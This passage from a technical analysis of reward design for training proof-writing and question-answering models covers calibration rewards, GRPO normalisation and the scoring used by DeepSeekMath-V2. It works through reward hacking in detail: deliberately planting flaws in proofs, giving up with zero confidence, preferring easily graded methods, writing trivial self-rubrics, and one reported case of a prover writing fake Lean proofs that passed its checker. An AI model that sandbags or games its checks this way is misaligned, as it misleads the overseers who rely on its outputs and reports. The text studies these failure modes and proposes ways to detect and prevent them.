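Hedging would make the self-scores useless for choosing among finished proofs. If the generator gave 0.5 to all 32 final proofs of a problem and eight were correct, choosing by self-score would be no better than choosing at random, which finds a correct proof a quarter of the time. The generator would also keep revising its correct proofs and might break them. The finished system's self-scores are too informative for it to be hedging on every proof, but it may still hedge on the ones that are hardest to judge.

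A middle score can be useful, though, when it depends on the proof. Suppose the verifier gives only 0 or 1, and one of the 32 proofs has a 45 percent chance of being correct while the others have 10 percent each. Under the absolute penalty, the best self-score is 0 for every proof, so the system can only pick at random and succeeds 11 percent of the time. Under the squared penalty, the best self-score is 0.5 for the promising proof and 0 for the rest, so the system picks the promising one and succeeds 45 percent of the time.

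To tell real uncertainty from a reflexive middle score, we can compare the verifier's scores for the proofs that the generator scored 0.5 with the verifier's scores for all proofs of the same problem. If the generator gives 0.5 regardless of the proof, the two sets of scores will look alike. If 0.5 reflects real uncertainty, a larger share of the proofs with that score should be half right or get different results when verified repeatedly. The comparison has to stay within one problem because a generator could give lower scores on harder problems without evaluating its proofs.

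Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can miss the difference. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. A model that is right 40 percent of the time and always states 40 percent has an error of zero. The difference shows up in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. This model's answers all tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance.

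*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction by splitting the squared error of stated confidences into parts. One part, resolution, measures how much the success rate varies between answers with different confidences, so it is zero for a constant score. The models' stated confidences had low resolution and were systematically too high. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, did better in both respects. A model may therefore have information about whether its answer is correct that its stated score leaves out.

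Training may also fail to break a model's habit of giving the same few scores. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a calibration reward lowered the calibration error, but stated confidences stayed concentrated on a few values and AUROC did not rise. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce values that the model produces. If a generator gives itself 0.5 in 99 percent of cases, all the self-scores in a group of eight answers will be 0.5 about 92 percent of the time, and GRPO then has no other self-score to compare.

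### Rewarding a stated probability

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. Let $c$ be the stated probability that an answer is correct, let $p$ be the true probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The absolute penalty, $|c-y|$, is not proper. The average reward under it, $pc + (1-p)(1-c)$, is a straight line in $c$, so it is highest at 0 or 1 unless $p = 0.5$. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right gets an average of 0.52 for stating 0.6 and 0.60 for stating 1. The squared penalty, $(c-y)^2$, known as the Brier score, is proper. It averages $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, and the model controls only the first term, which is smallest at $c=p$.

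Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score in a method they call RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence. It then receives

$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

This reward has two proven properties. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals $p$, the true probability that the answer is right. Among answers with confidences set this way, the average reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, because it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it grows without limit, so it lacks the second guarantee and can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher average reward than the answer most likely to be right.

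*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over different tolerances for error. Suppose each reader uses an answer only if the stated confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and gains $1-t$ if the answer is right but loses $t$ if it is wrong. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly half of the RLCR reward. An honest confidence therefore helps both cautious and bold readers decide whether to use an answer, while a three-point self-score is too coarse to distinguish between them.

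Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. In a separate run, they trained on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers. They rewarded the comparison model only for correctness.

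| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The rise in AUROC matters as much as the fall in calibration error, because giving a middle score by reflex could not have produced it. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. On HotpotQA, when the model rewarded only for correctness was asked to do the same uncertainty analysis, its calibration error fell only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

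RLCR did less well in mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate classifier trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers. RLCR's written analyses also seldom discussed particular steps of the solution. When Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 more specific analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, its AUROC rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. The mathematics problems had answers that a program could check, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method would work with a fallible proof verifier.

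### How GRPO can undo a proper score

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if training follows the average reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks this condition. In a simulation, they used the logarithmic score as the reward to train a minimal model to predict yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With the division, the model learned to predict 99 percent when the true probability was above one half and 1 percent when it was below. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 without the division.

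A language model with 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern when it predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The division had almost no effect on accuracy in either experiment, so a designer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

In these experiments, all predictions in a group concern the same outcome. Once they cluster above one half, their rewards spread more widely when the outcome is "no" than when it is "yes". Dividing by this spread therefore shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for being right. When the predictions lie close together, each reward depends almost entirely on the prediction's position in the group, $z$, measured in standard deviations. The reward is about $z$ for a "yes" and $-z$ for a "no", so if "yes" has probability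 $p$, the average is $(2p-1)z$. This pushes every prediction toward the likelier extreme, as an absolute penalty would. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but did not train a model with that score.

Groups in proof training are different because each answer contains its own proof and gets its own verdict. The distortion should be strongest when every proof in a group fails, because then only the self-assessment reward varies. At a success rate of 0.1, this happens in 43 percent of groups of eight. The division would give these groups extra influence and pull self-scores toward 0, so it may reduce hedging by making the generator too certain. Damani and colleagues removed the division from their training.

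In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report worse results from training an 8-billion-parameter model with RLCR. Calibration improved, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 32.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for ordinary GRPO, and the stated confidences became concentrated near the extremes. They give the GRPO formula with the division and don't mention removing it for RLCR. If they kept it, that might explain the extreme confidences. On an easier benchmark, RLCR's accuracy was slightly higher than GRPO's.

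A later test without the division found smaller losses in accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the same reward. Across four datasets split by difficulty, its accuracy fell at most about two percentage points below that of a model rewarded only for correctness.

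Ma and colleagues' own method returns to an absolute difference but compares the stated confidence with a new target, the average of the answer's correctness (0 or 1) and the share of correct answers in its group. If a quarter of the group is correct, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. The expected absolute difference is smallest at the median target, so a model that cannot tell whether its answer is right scores best by stating 0.125, although its true chance is 0.25. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not proper. The theorem Ma and colleagues offer to support it assumes a strictly proper rule.

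The method nevertheless worked well. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, its calibration error was 0.128 and its accuracy 60.8 percent, compared with 0.139 and 56.5 percent for Ma and colleagues' version of RLCR. The target explains only part of this, because the method also applied the confidence reward to just the text that states the confidence, and the calibration error doubled without that separation. With the group's success rate as the only target, the error rose to 0.209. That variant still had an AUROC of 0.85 on the 2024 AIME problems, although its target was the same for every answer to a problem, so recognising hard problems was apparently enough. A score that reflects only how hard a problem is would be of little use for choosing among 32 proofs of the same theorem.

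### Better self-scores for proofs

A finer scale for the generator's self-scores would not help on its own. Under an absolute penalty, the generator does best by giving the median of its beliefs about the verifier's score. The verifier has only three possible scores, so the median is one of them, apart from exact ties, and the generator would have no reason to use the values in between. Averaging several self-critiques of the same proof would produce intermediate values without changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues averaged confidences over several analyses of the same answer, calibration improved only modestly, because the repeated analyses mostly agreed.

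With a proper rule, a finer scale does help. Tan and colleagues prove that when a model must choose its confidence from a fixed list, a suitable reward favours one of the two values nearest to the true probability. With the Brier score, the best report can be off by up to 0.25 on the three-point scale, but by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Half-right proofs make a middle score ambiguous. Under a squared penalty, the generator does best by predicting the mean of the verifier's score, which is 0.5 both for a proof that is surely half-right and for one that is equally likely to be correct or worthless. The generator could instead state a probability for each of the three scores, with a squared penalty on each. It could also state only the probability that the proof will score 1, which is all the system needs to choose proofs and decide when to stop. Revision would then end when that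 probability reached a chosen level, such as 90 percent, instead of at a perfect self-score. Tan and colleagues' theory covers only answers that are right or wrong, and they leave partial credit to future work.

The meta-verifier would also need a new role. In DeepSeekMath-V2, critique quality multiplies the closeness of the scores, and this product would spoil a proper rule. Suppose self-critiques get full marks on correct proofs but an average of $m$ on failed ones, where the generator has to find real defects. With the reward $m\,(1-(c-y)^2)$ on failed proofs, the best stated probability becomes

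$$c = \frac{p}{p + m(1-p)}.$$

At $m = 0.5$, a generator with a 40 percent chance of being right does best by stating 57 percent. Adding critique quality as a separate term would remove this distortion if the critique's rating did not depend on the stated probability. But the generator could then earn the full reward for an accurate probability even if it invented the defects supporting it. Multiplying by critique quality was meant to prevent this.

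## Writing a flawed proof on purpose

A generator can also raise its self-assessment reward by deliberately putting an error in the proof. It could divide by zero or leave out the inductive step, then report that defect. The self-score of 0 matches the verifier's and the defect is real, so the response earns the full 0.24. An honest attempt that fails may earn less, because the generator can correctly score the proof as flawed but misidentify the error.

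The error can be simple. The scoring criteria give 0 to a solution with severe omissions, so the generator could prove only an easy special case and write in its self-critique that the general case is missing. The generator is prompted for "the best solution you can give", but the reward doesn't measure whether it could have done better. Shao and colleagues report no deliberate failures in their training.

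### When failing on purpose pays

Suppose that an honest attempt scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and that the generator recognises which of the two has happened. A success earns 1.00. A failure earns $0.24m$, where $m$ is the average critique quality on real failures. An honest attempt is therefore worth $p + 0.24\,m(1-p)$ on average, and a planted flaw pays better when

$$0.24 > p + 0.24\,m(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{0.24(1-m)}{1-0.24m}.$$

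The table shows what honest attempts earn, for comparison with the 0.24 that a planted flaw earns every time.

| Critique quality $m$ on real failures | Honest attempt, $p = 0.05$ | Honest attempt, $p = 0.10$ | Honest attempt, $p = 0.20$ | Planting pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.39 | never |

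At $m = 1$, a real failure earns the same reward as a planted one, so the generator loses no reward by trying to write a correct proof. It has an incentive to plant a flaw only because real failures are harder to diagnose.

Several assumptions affect the threshold. A generator that cannot tell whether its proofs are correct, and so confesses after every attempt, earns only 0.76 on a correct proof. At $m = 0.5$ this raises the threshold from 14 to 19 percent. Half-right proofs lower the threshold, because they earn some proof reward, which the generator gives up by planting a fatal flaw. If a fifth of honest attempts are half-right, the threshold at $m = 0.5$ is only 5 percent, and if a third are, planting a flaw is never worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the verifier always detects the planted flaw, but a miss would only help the generator, which would receive 0.76 for the flawed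 proof.

In a milder version of the strategy, the generator aims for a half-right proof. Suppose a proof is either correct, with probability $p$, or has a minor gap that the generator struggles to locate. At $m = 0.5$, the honest response earns 1.00 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. The generator could instead leave out a routine detail, report the omission and score itself 0.5. If the verifier still scores the proof 0.5, this earns 0.62 in both cases, even though the critique misses the original gap in the second. The omission therefore has a higher expected reward than the honest response whenever $p$ is below 24 percent. It also does less visible damage than a fatal flaw, because the rest of the proof is a serious attempt.

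The generator can do better still if it tries honestly first, submits the proof if it succeeds, and plants a flaw only after it recognises a failure. This earns $p + 0.24(1-p)$, which beats the honest strategy at every success rate below 1 as long as $m$ is below 1. The generator can even keep the failed proof, add an obvious error next to the obscure one, and report only the obvious one. No correct proof is lost this way, but the generator learns to describe errors it made on purpose, and readers of the self-critique learn nothing about the real obstacle. The threshold in the table therefore applies to a generator that gives up before it knows how the attempt would have ended, for instance because the problem looks hard.

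The strength of the incentive in DeepSeekMath-V2 depends on $m$, which Shao and colleagues do not publish for the generator. The nearest figure is the average rating of 0.96 for the trained verifier's analyses. Some of those analyses passed easily because they reported no defects. If half did so and got full marks, the other half averaged 0.92, which would put the threshold at about 2.5 percent. Shao and colleagues also write that when the finished generator reaches its limit of 128,000 tokens (word fragments) on a hard problem, it identifies its proof as invalid but cannot fix every issue it has found. Planting flaws would add little to such a generator's reward. The incentive was probably stronger earlier in training, and on problems where the generator's attempts fail for reasons it cannot identify.

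GRPO can also raise the threshold. Suppose four answers in a group of eight plant a flaw and four try honestly, with $m = 0.5$ for each real failure. If all four honest attempts fail, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference between the 0.24 for a planted flaw and the 0.12 for a real failure, as it does with confessions. If some succeed, the honest answers earn more on average, but the division shrinks their advantage because the rewards are more spread out. Averaged over all possible numbers of successes, planting a flaw has the higher advantage up to a success rate of about 29 percent, twice the threshold without the division.

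### Models that stopped trying to answer

The closest experiments come from question answering, where Tan and colleagues studied models that give an answer and state a confidence $c$. A correct answer receives a reward of $f(c)$ and an incorrect one $g(c)$. With badly chosen $f$ and $g$, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly, or declining to answer, with a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. It is the same strategy as planting a flaw, except that the model only has to state a low confidence, not explain what is wrong.

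They set three conditions for a reward that a model cannot hack in this way:

- Interpretability: higher confidence must raise the reward for a correct answer and lower the reward for an incorrect one.
- Proper scoring: the reward must be a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence.
- Best effort: the average reward for an honest model with probability $p$ of being right, $p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$, must rise with $p$.

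The first condition follows from the second. The third rules out deliberate failure because it rewards every gain in ability. Tan and colleagues prove that, once proper scoring holds, best effort requires only that a correct answer earn at least as much as an incorrect one as the confidence $c$ approaches zero.

A proper scoring rule can still fail this test. Tan and colleagues tested a version of the RLCR reward with the squared error doubled, called Brier-2, in which $f(c) = 1 - 2(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -2c^2$. Under it, an honest model earns on average

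$$p\bigl(1-2(1-p)^2\bigr) - 2(1-p)p^2 = p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p.$$

This average is negative whenever $p$ is below 1/2. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so the model does better by not trying on any question it would probably get wrong. The average loss from an honest attempt is largest at $p = 1/4$, where it is 0.125. A logarithmic version, Log-1, gives $1 + \ln c$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for an incorrect one, and its average is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. Under RLCR itself, the average is $p^2$, which is never negative.

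Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of the HotpotQA reading questions. In one version, HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two of the ten source texts from each question. They removed two irrelevant texts from easy questions, one of the two relevant texts from medium questions, and both relevant texts from hard questions. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent after training.

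| Test questions | Correctness only | RLCR | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| DeepMath-103K | 42.4 | 40.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BigMath | 67.4 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 63.4 |

Under Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and more than half on hard ones. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the model choosing harder questions to get wrong. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That is a sensible reply to a hard question, since both relevant texts are missing, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should abstain or guess in such cases. But missing texts do not justify the lost answers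 on easy questions, which kept both relevant texts, or on DeepMath, where the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only calibration and not correctness, accuracy was close to zero on all four datasets.

The theory predicts where failing earns more reward, but it predicts poorly how often a model will fail. On the hardest third of BigMath, the model trained for correctness alone got 32 percent right, far below the Brier-2 threshold of one half, yet training with Brier-2 lowered this only to 31.9 percent. On the easiest third of DeepMath, the model trained for correctness reached 53 percent, just above the threshold, but Brier-2 wiped out accuracy there and on the rest of the dataset. Accuracy on the whole dataset seems to have mattered more than accuracy on the single question. With correctness rewards alone, the model reached about two thirds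 on BigMath and HotpotQA, where Brier-2 did little harm, and only 42 percent on the other two datasets, where it did a lot. All four runs started with accuracies below one half. Perhaps the model improved quickly enough on BigMath and HotpotQA for honest answers to become worthwhile, much as some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models escaped collapse. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

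The usual measures of calibration did not reveal the problem, and they favored the rewards that caused it. On hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, the Brier-2 model had a calibration error of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.14 and 0.78 for RLCR. Log-1 did better still, at 0.02 and 0.98. A model that gives up and reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated on those answers, and the few questions it still attempts are easy to tell apart from the rest.

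Accuracy fell less for a second model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters. It answered 21.3 percent of the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions correctly after training for correctness, 13.8 percent after training with Brier-2 and 10.5 percent with Log-1. On the easy questions, its accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Tan and colleagues also trained Google's small Gemma 4 model on this dataset and found that its results largely matched the theory.

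### From short answers to proofs

These runs show that a model can learn to fail for the sake of its self-assessment without anyone showing it how. They are weaker evidence that a proof generator would do the same, because the models are small and their answers are only a number, a formula or a few words. A program marks each answer right or wrong, with no partial credit, though for HotpotQA it measures the overlap in wording with the reference answer, which is not quite an exact check. Tan and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions from DeepMath, partly because testing real understanding there would require grading a proof, which they considered unreliable.

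Planting a flaw in a proof is also harder to discover by chance than the strategy in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where the model only had to output "Unknown" and a zero. A proof generator has to write a flawed proof and describe the flaw accurately. But it starts from the verifier's weights and has seen many flawed proofs, so it would not need to learn much to do this.

The rewards differ in size as well. Brier-2 makes honest attempts on hard questions worth less than zero, while DeepSeekMath-V2 never gives a negative reward. Its best-effort condition is easy to check at $m = 1$. A generator that recognises the outcome earns $0.24 + 0.76p$, which rises with $p$. One that confesses after every attempt earns

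$$0.76p + 0.24(1-p) = 0.24 + 0.52p,$$

which also rises, because 0.76 exceeds 0.24. If the two weights were 0.4 and 0.6, the same generator would earn $0.6 - 0.2p$, and every correct proof would reduce its reward.

Imperfect critiques break the condition in a way that Tan and colleagues' theory does not cover. In their setting, two wrong answers with the same confidence earn the same reward, whether or not the model was trying. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the reward for a wrong proof also depends on how well the generator explains the error. The reward for honest attempts still rises with the success rate $p$, but it starts from $0.24m$, while a planted flaw guarantees 0.24, so honest attempts earn less when $p$ is low.

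### What could make failure less attractive

One remedy is to give correctness more weight. Going from Brier-2 to RLCR does this by halving the weight of the confidence term, and it restored almost all of the lost accuracy in Tan and colleagues' runs. In DeepSeekMath-V2's formula, replacing 0.24 by a general weight $w$ changes the threshold to

$$p < \frac{w(1-m)}{1-wm}.$$

At $m = 0.5$, cutting $w$ from 0.24 to 0.10 lowers the threshold from 14 to 5 percent. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the same cut lowers the threshold only from 29 to 26 percent in the group of eight described earlier, because the weight cancels out whenever all the honest attempts fail. Removing the division would help more than reducing the weight. While $m$ is below 1, a planted flaw earns slightly more than a badly diagnosed one at any positive weight.

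Clipping, the second remedy, keeps the stated confidence away from 0 and 1. It suits the logarithmic reward, whose penalties have no limit. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the logarithm to about 0.19, so that failing on purpose could increase the reward only at confidences below 1/203. The lowest confidence their models could state was 1/202. Accuracy on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions was then 20.9 percent, almost the same as with correctness rewards alone, and the models did not collapse on DeepMath. At the full weight of Log-1, the lowest permitted confidence would have to be about 27 percent, which would make the scale useless for hard questions.

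DeepSeekMath-V2 has no such extreme penalty to clip. Its designers could forbid a self-score of 0, but that would reduce the reward for honestly admitting a real flaw along with the reward for planting one. Clipping the critique rating would be more useful. If a rating of 0.5 counted as full marks, a real failure with a partly correct diagnosis would earn as much as a planted failure. However, the generator could then mix invented defects with real ones in its critique without losing reward.

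A third proposal puts a margin between correct and incorrect answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. They objected that under RLCR the worst reward for a correct answer equals the best reward for an incorrect one: both are zero. They call the second case a "safe failure" loophole. Their alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward, pays

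$$1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr) \ \text{ for a correct answer}, \qquad -\beta_2 c^2 \ \text{ for an incorrect one},$$

with positive constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. A correct answer now earns at least 1 and an incorrect one at most 0.

The difference in accuracy was sometimes large. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the 3-billion-parameter model got 43.1 percent right when trained for correctness, 22.3 percent with RLCR and 45.5 percent with the margin. A 4-billion-parameter model got 45.7, 28.5 and 45.5 percent under the same three methods. The largest model did better on this test with RLCR than with correctness training (65.2 versus 61.1 percent), but worse on questions from a dataset it had not trained on (24.4 versus 40.7 percent). Xuan and colleagues call these losses reward hacking. As with Brier-2, the 3-billion-parameter RLCR model's calibration looked excellent,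 with an AUROC of 0.94 on Natural Questions.

This conflicts with Tan and colleagues, who prove that RLCR cannot be hacked and found that it hardly reduced accuracy. The proof assumes that the model states its true chance of being right, which an untrained model does not. The average RLCR reward for stating $c$ when the true chance is $p$ is $2pc - c^2$, which is negative when $c$ is more than twice $p$. Before training, Xuan and colleagues' smallest model answered 34 percent of Natural Questions correctly with search, and it stated a confidence of about 90 percent on questions it got wrong. If it stated 90 percent on every question, an attempt would earn −0.19 on average. Giving up with zero confidence would immediately raise its reward, though learning to state 34 percent would raise it more.

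Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues' models also started out overconfident. Tan and colleagues removed the division from GRPO. Xuan and colleagues also trained with GRPO, and if they kept the division, it may have strengthened their models' tendency to give up. The two groups also used different tasks and search tools, so comparing their results cannot show which difference was responsible.

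The margin turns out to be the first remedy in another form. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward can be rewritten as

$$(1+\beta)\,y - \beta\,(c-y)^2,$$

which is RLCR with more weight on correctness. Xuan and colleagues also tried the direct route, cutting the squared error to a third of its weight, and the smallest model then got 44.5 percent of Natural Questions right, close to the result with the margin. At that weight, the overconfident attempt from the example above would earn +0.16 instead of −0.19. If the two constants differ, the margin survives but the rule is no longer proper. With $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 2$, a model with an even chance of being right does best by stating 33 percent.

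DeepSeekMath-V2 already rewards correct proofs much more than failed ones, with at least 0.76 for a correct proof and at most 0.24 for a failed one. A generator that has found a correct proof therefore does better by submitting it. It may still do better by planting a flaw than by looking for a correct proof, because a real attempt will usually fail and may then earn less than 0.24.

A model can have more opportunity to fail on purpose when it predicts its result early. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) contrasts RLCR and the margin-separated reward, which judge confidence in the current answer, with its own method, which trains an agent to predict whether its task will eventually succeed. An agent that predicts failure early still controls the outcome, so it could fail on purpose to make the prediction correct. A proof generator that looks at a problem and decides it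 will fail is in much the same position.

For proofs, removing the hard problems or narrowing the difference between planted and real failures is more promising. Filtering by success rate works better here than against false confessions. At $m = 0.5$ and without the division, a problem that the generator solves a quarter of the time is well above the 14 percent threshold. But a filter does not discourage planting flaws after a real failure, which benefits the generator at any success rate below 1. Only better diagnosis of real errors, or a lower reward for describing trivial ones, would discourage that.

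Some planted flaws should also be easy to detect. If a critique identifies the exact flaw and the generator can fix it, one round of revision should produce a correct proof. A designer could measure how often this happens as training proceeds. An honest generator has already fixed the defects it can fix, as its prompt instructs, so a growing share of proofs that become correct after one trivial repair would suggest planted flaws. The test would miss a generator that submits a stub because it cannot solve the problem. To catch these cases, the designer could train a second generator on the proof reward alone and compare success rates on the hardest problems. This comparison revealed the losses in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

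## Choosing proofs that are easy to grade

A generator that is trying to succeed can still raise its self-assessment reward by choosing arguments whose grade it can predict. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the training problems and scoring criteria are fixed, so the generator can choose only the method, length and level of detail of its proof. In geometry, for example, it could replace a short argument about angles with pages of coordinate algebra, which it can check line by line. A system that writes its own exercises or grading criteria has more freedom to make its grades predictable.

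Shao and colleagues do not report which methods their generator preferred or whether the mix changed during training.

### What a predictable grade is worth

Let $p$ be the success rate of a method and $q$ the average self-assessment reward it brings, before weighting. If every proof scores either 0 or 1, the average total reward is

$$0.76p + 0.24q.$$

Suppose one method succeeds half the time and the generator nearly always knows whether it has worked, so that $p = 0.50$ and $q = 0.95$. A second method succeeds more often but is harder to judge, with $p = 0.55$ and $q = 0.70$. The first earns a reward of 0.608 and the second 0.586, so the method that produces fewer correct proofs gets the higher reward. Raising $q$ by one percentage point adds as much reward as raising $p$ by 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32, percentage points.

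If critiques of failed proofs get full marks, a generator can earn at least half of the self-assessment reward by always giving the likelier verdict. Predictability can therefore add at most 0.5 to $q$, which makes up for a drop of at most about 16 percentage points in the success rate. If those critiques get only half marks on average, this maximum rises to 21 points.

The difference of 0.022 between the two methods is also small compared with the spread of about 0.4 in rewards between individual proofs. The generator would have to write more than 600 proofs by each method before the difference equalled one standard error. But one pass through the 17,503 training problems, with eight proofs each, would produce about 140,000 proofs, so a weak preference could build up if it applied to many problems.

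The proof reward can also favour methods that are easy to grade, because $p$ measures how often the verifier accepts a proof, not how often the proof is correct. Suppose 60 percent of a generator's geometric proofs are correct, and the verifier accepts 80 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the flawed ones, or 52 percent in total. Suppose also that only 50 percent of its coordinate proofs are correct, but the verifier accepts 98 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the flawed ones, or 54 percent in total. The coordinate method then earns a higher reward even though it fails more often. Removing the self-assessment reward would not remove this incentive.

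### Signs in proof training

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters. They rewarded only the proof, with a score of 0 or 1. Human experts judged that SU-01, with repeated checking and revision, solved ten of the twelve problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

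Li and colleagues say its main strength is translating problems into formal frameworks, such as coordinates or complex numbers for geometry and recurrences for functional equations. On one geometry problem, it used complex numbers where contestants would typically look for angles and auxiliary constructions. The two problems it failed depend on preserving a combinatorial structure or proving that a strategy works.

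A preference for easily graded methods would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Algebra may suit a language model, and SU-01 had already learned from 338,000 worked examples written by another model before any proof was graded. Li and colleagues do not compare how often it used each method before and after the proof training. They also consider the complex-number solution elegant, so that method was not a bad choice for the problem.

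They were more worried about responses that might confuse the grader. Before grading, they replaced a response with a harmless fallback answer if it contained stray markers from the chat format, unmatched markers around the model's reasoning, or severe repetition. They did this as a precaution and do not report that SU-01 had exploited such defects.

LongCat-Flash-Prover, a system that writes proofs in Lean, learned to exploit its checking procedure during training. Its pass rate surged around the 80th training step. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the checking procedure let the model add its own commands and helper definitions, and that the model had learned to write fake proofs that passed. The developers fixed the reward and resumed training from step 80, which largely suppressed the cheating. Exploiting loopholes in the checking procedure is different from preferring one valid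 proof method to another.

### Models that write their own criteria

The incentive is stronger when a model helps write the test. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric, or list of criteria, before answering an instruction. Half the reward depended on whether the answer met the model's own rubric, 30 percent on whether it met a reference rubric, and 20 percent on format. A separate model checked the answer against both rubrics.

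Yu and colleagues warn that a model could earn this reward by writing a few trivial criteria, though they do not report that theirs did. To prevent this, they add a format reward that peaks at ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. It discourages very short rubrics but not easy ones. Suppose a model writes ten equally weighted criteria and its answer will fail one. It earns 0.45 for meeting its own rubric and 0.20 for format, a total of 0.65. Dropping the difficult criterion raises the total to 0.66, and replacing it with a trivial one raises it to 0.70. Only the reward for meeting the reference rubric, whose requirements the model did not choose, discourages this substitution.

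The experiments support keeping that outside standard. Yu and colleagues tested the rubrics by giving them to another model as a guide for judging answers. The judge scored 71.7 percent with rubrics written before reinforcement learning, 74.6 percent with those written after training with the reference rubric alone, and 68.1 percent with those written after training with self-written rubrics alone. Yet the model trained only on its own rubrics followed instructions slightly better than the one trained only on reference rubrics. Its criteria had become useful reminders for its own writing but were worse for judging answers.

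In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes criteria for its own mathematical reasoning. A criterion qualifies only if some attempts at the problem meet it, others fail it, and meeting it correlates with a right final answer. The model also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that qualify. When Sheng and colleagues removed that reward, the criteria became easier to satisfy as training continued, and their correlation with right answers stayed flat instead of rising as it did with the reward.

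This test needs problems with known answers. In proof training, the verifier's score would have to replace the known answer, so the test would select criteria that predict the verifier's verdict, including its mistakes. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids most of this problem by fixing its criteria in advance. Its generator still has a little freedom over what gets checked in its self-critique, because the meta-verifier examines only the defects that the generator names.

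### Exploiting criteria that someone else wrote

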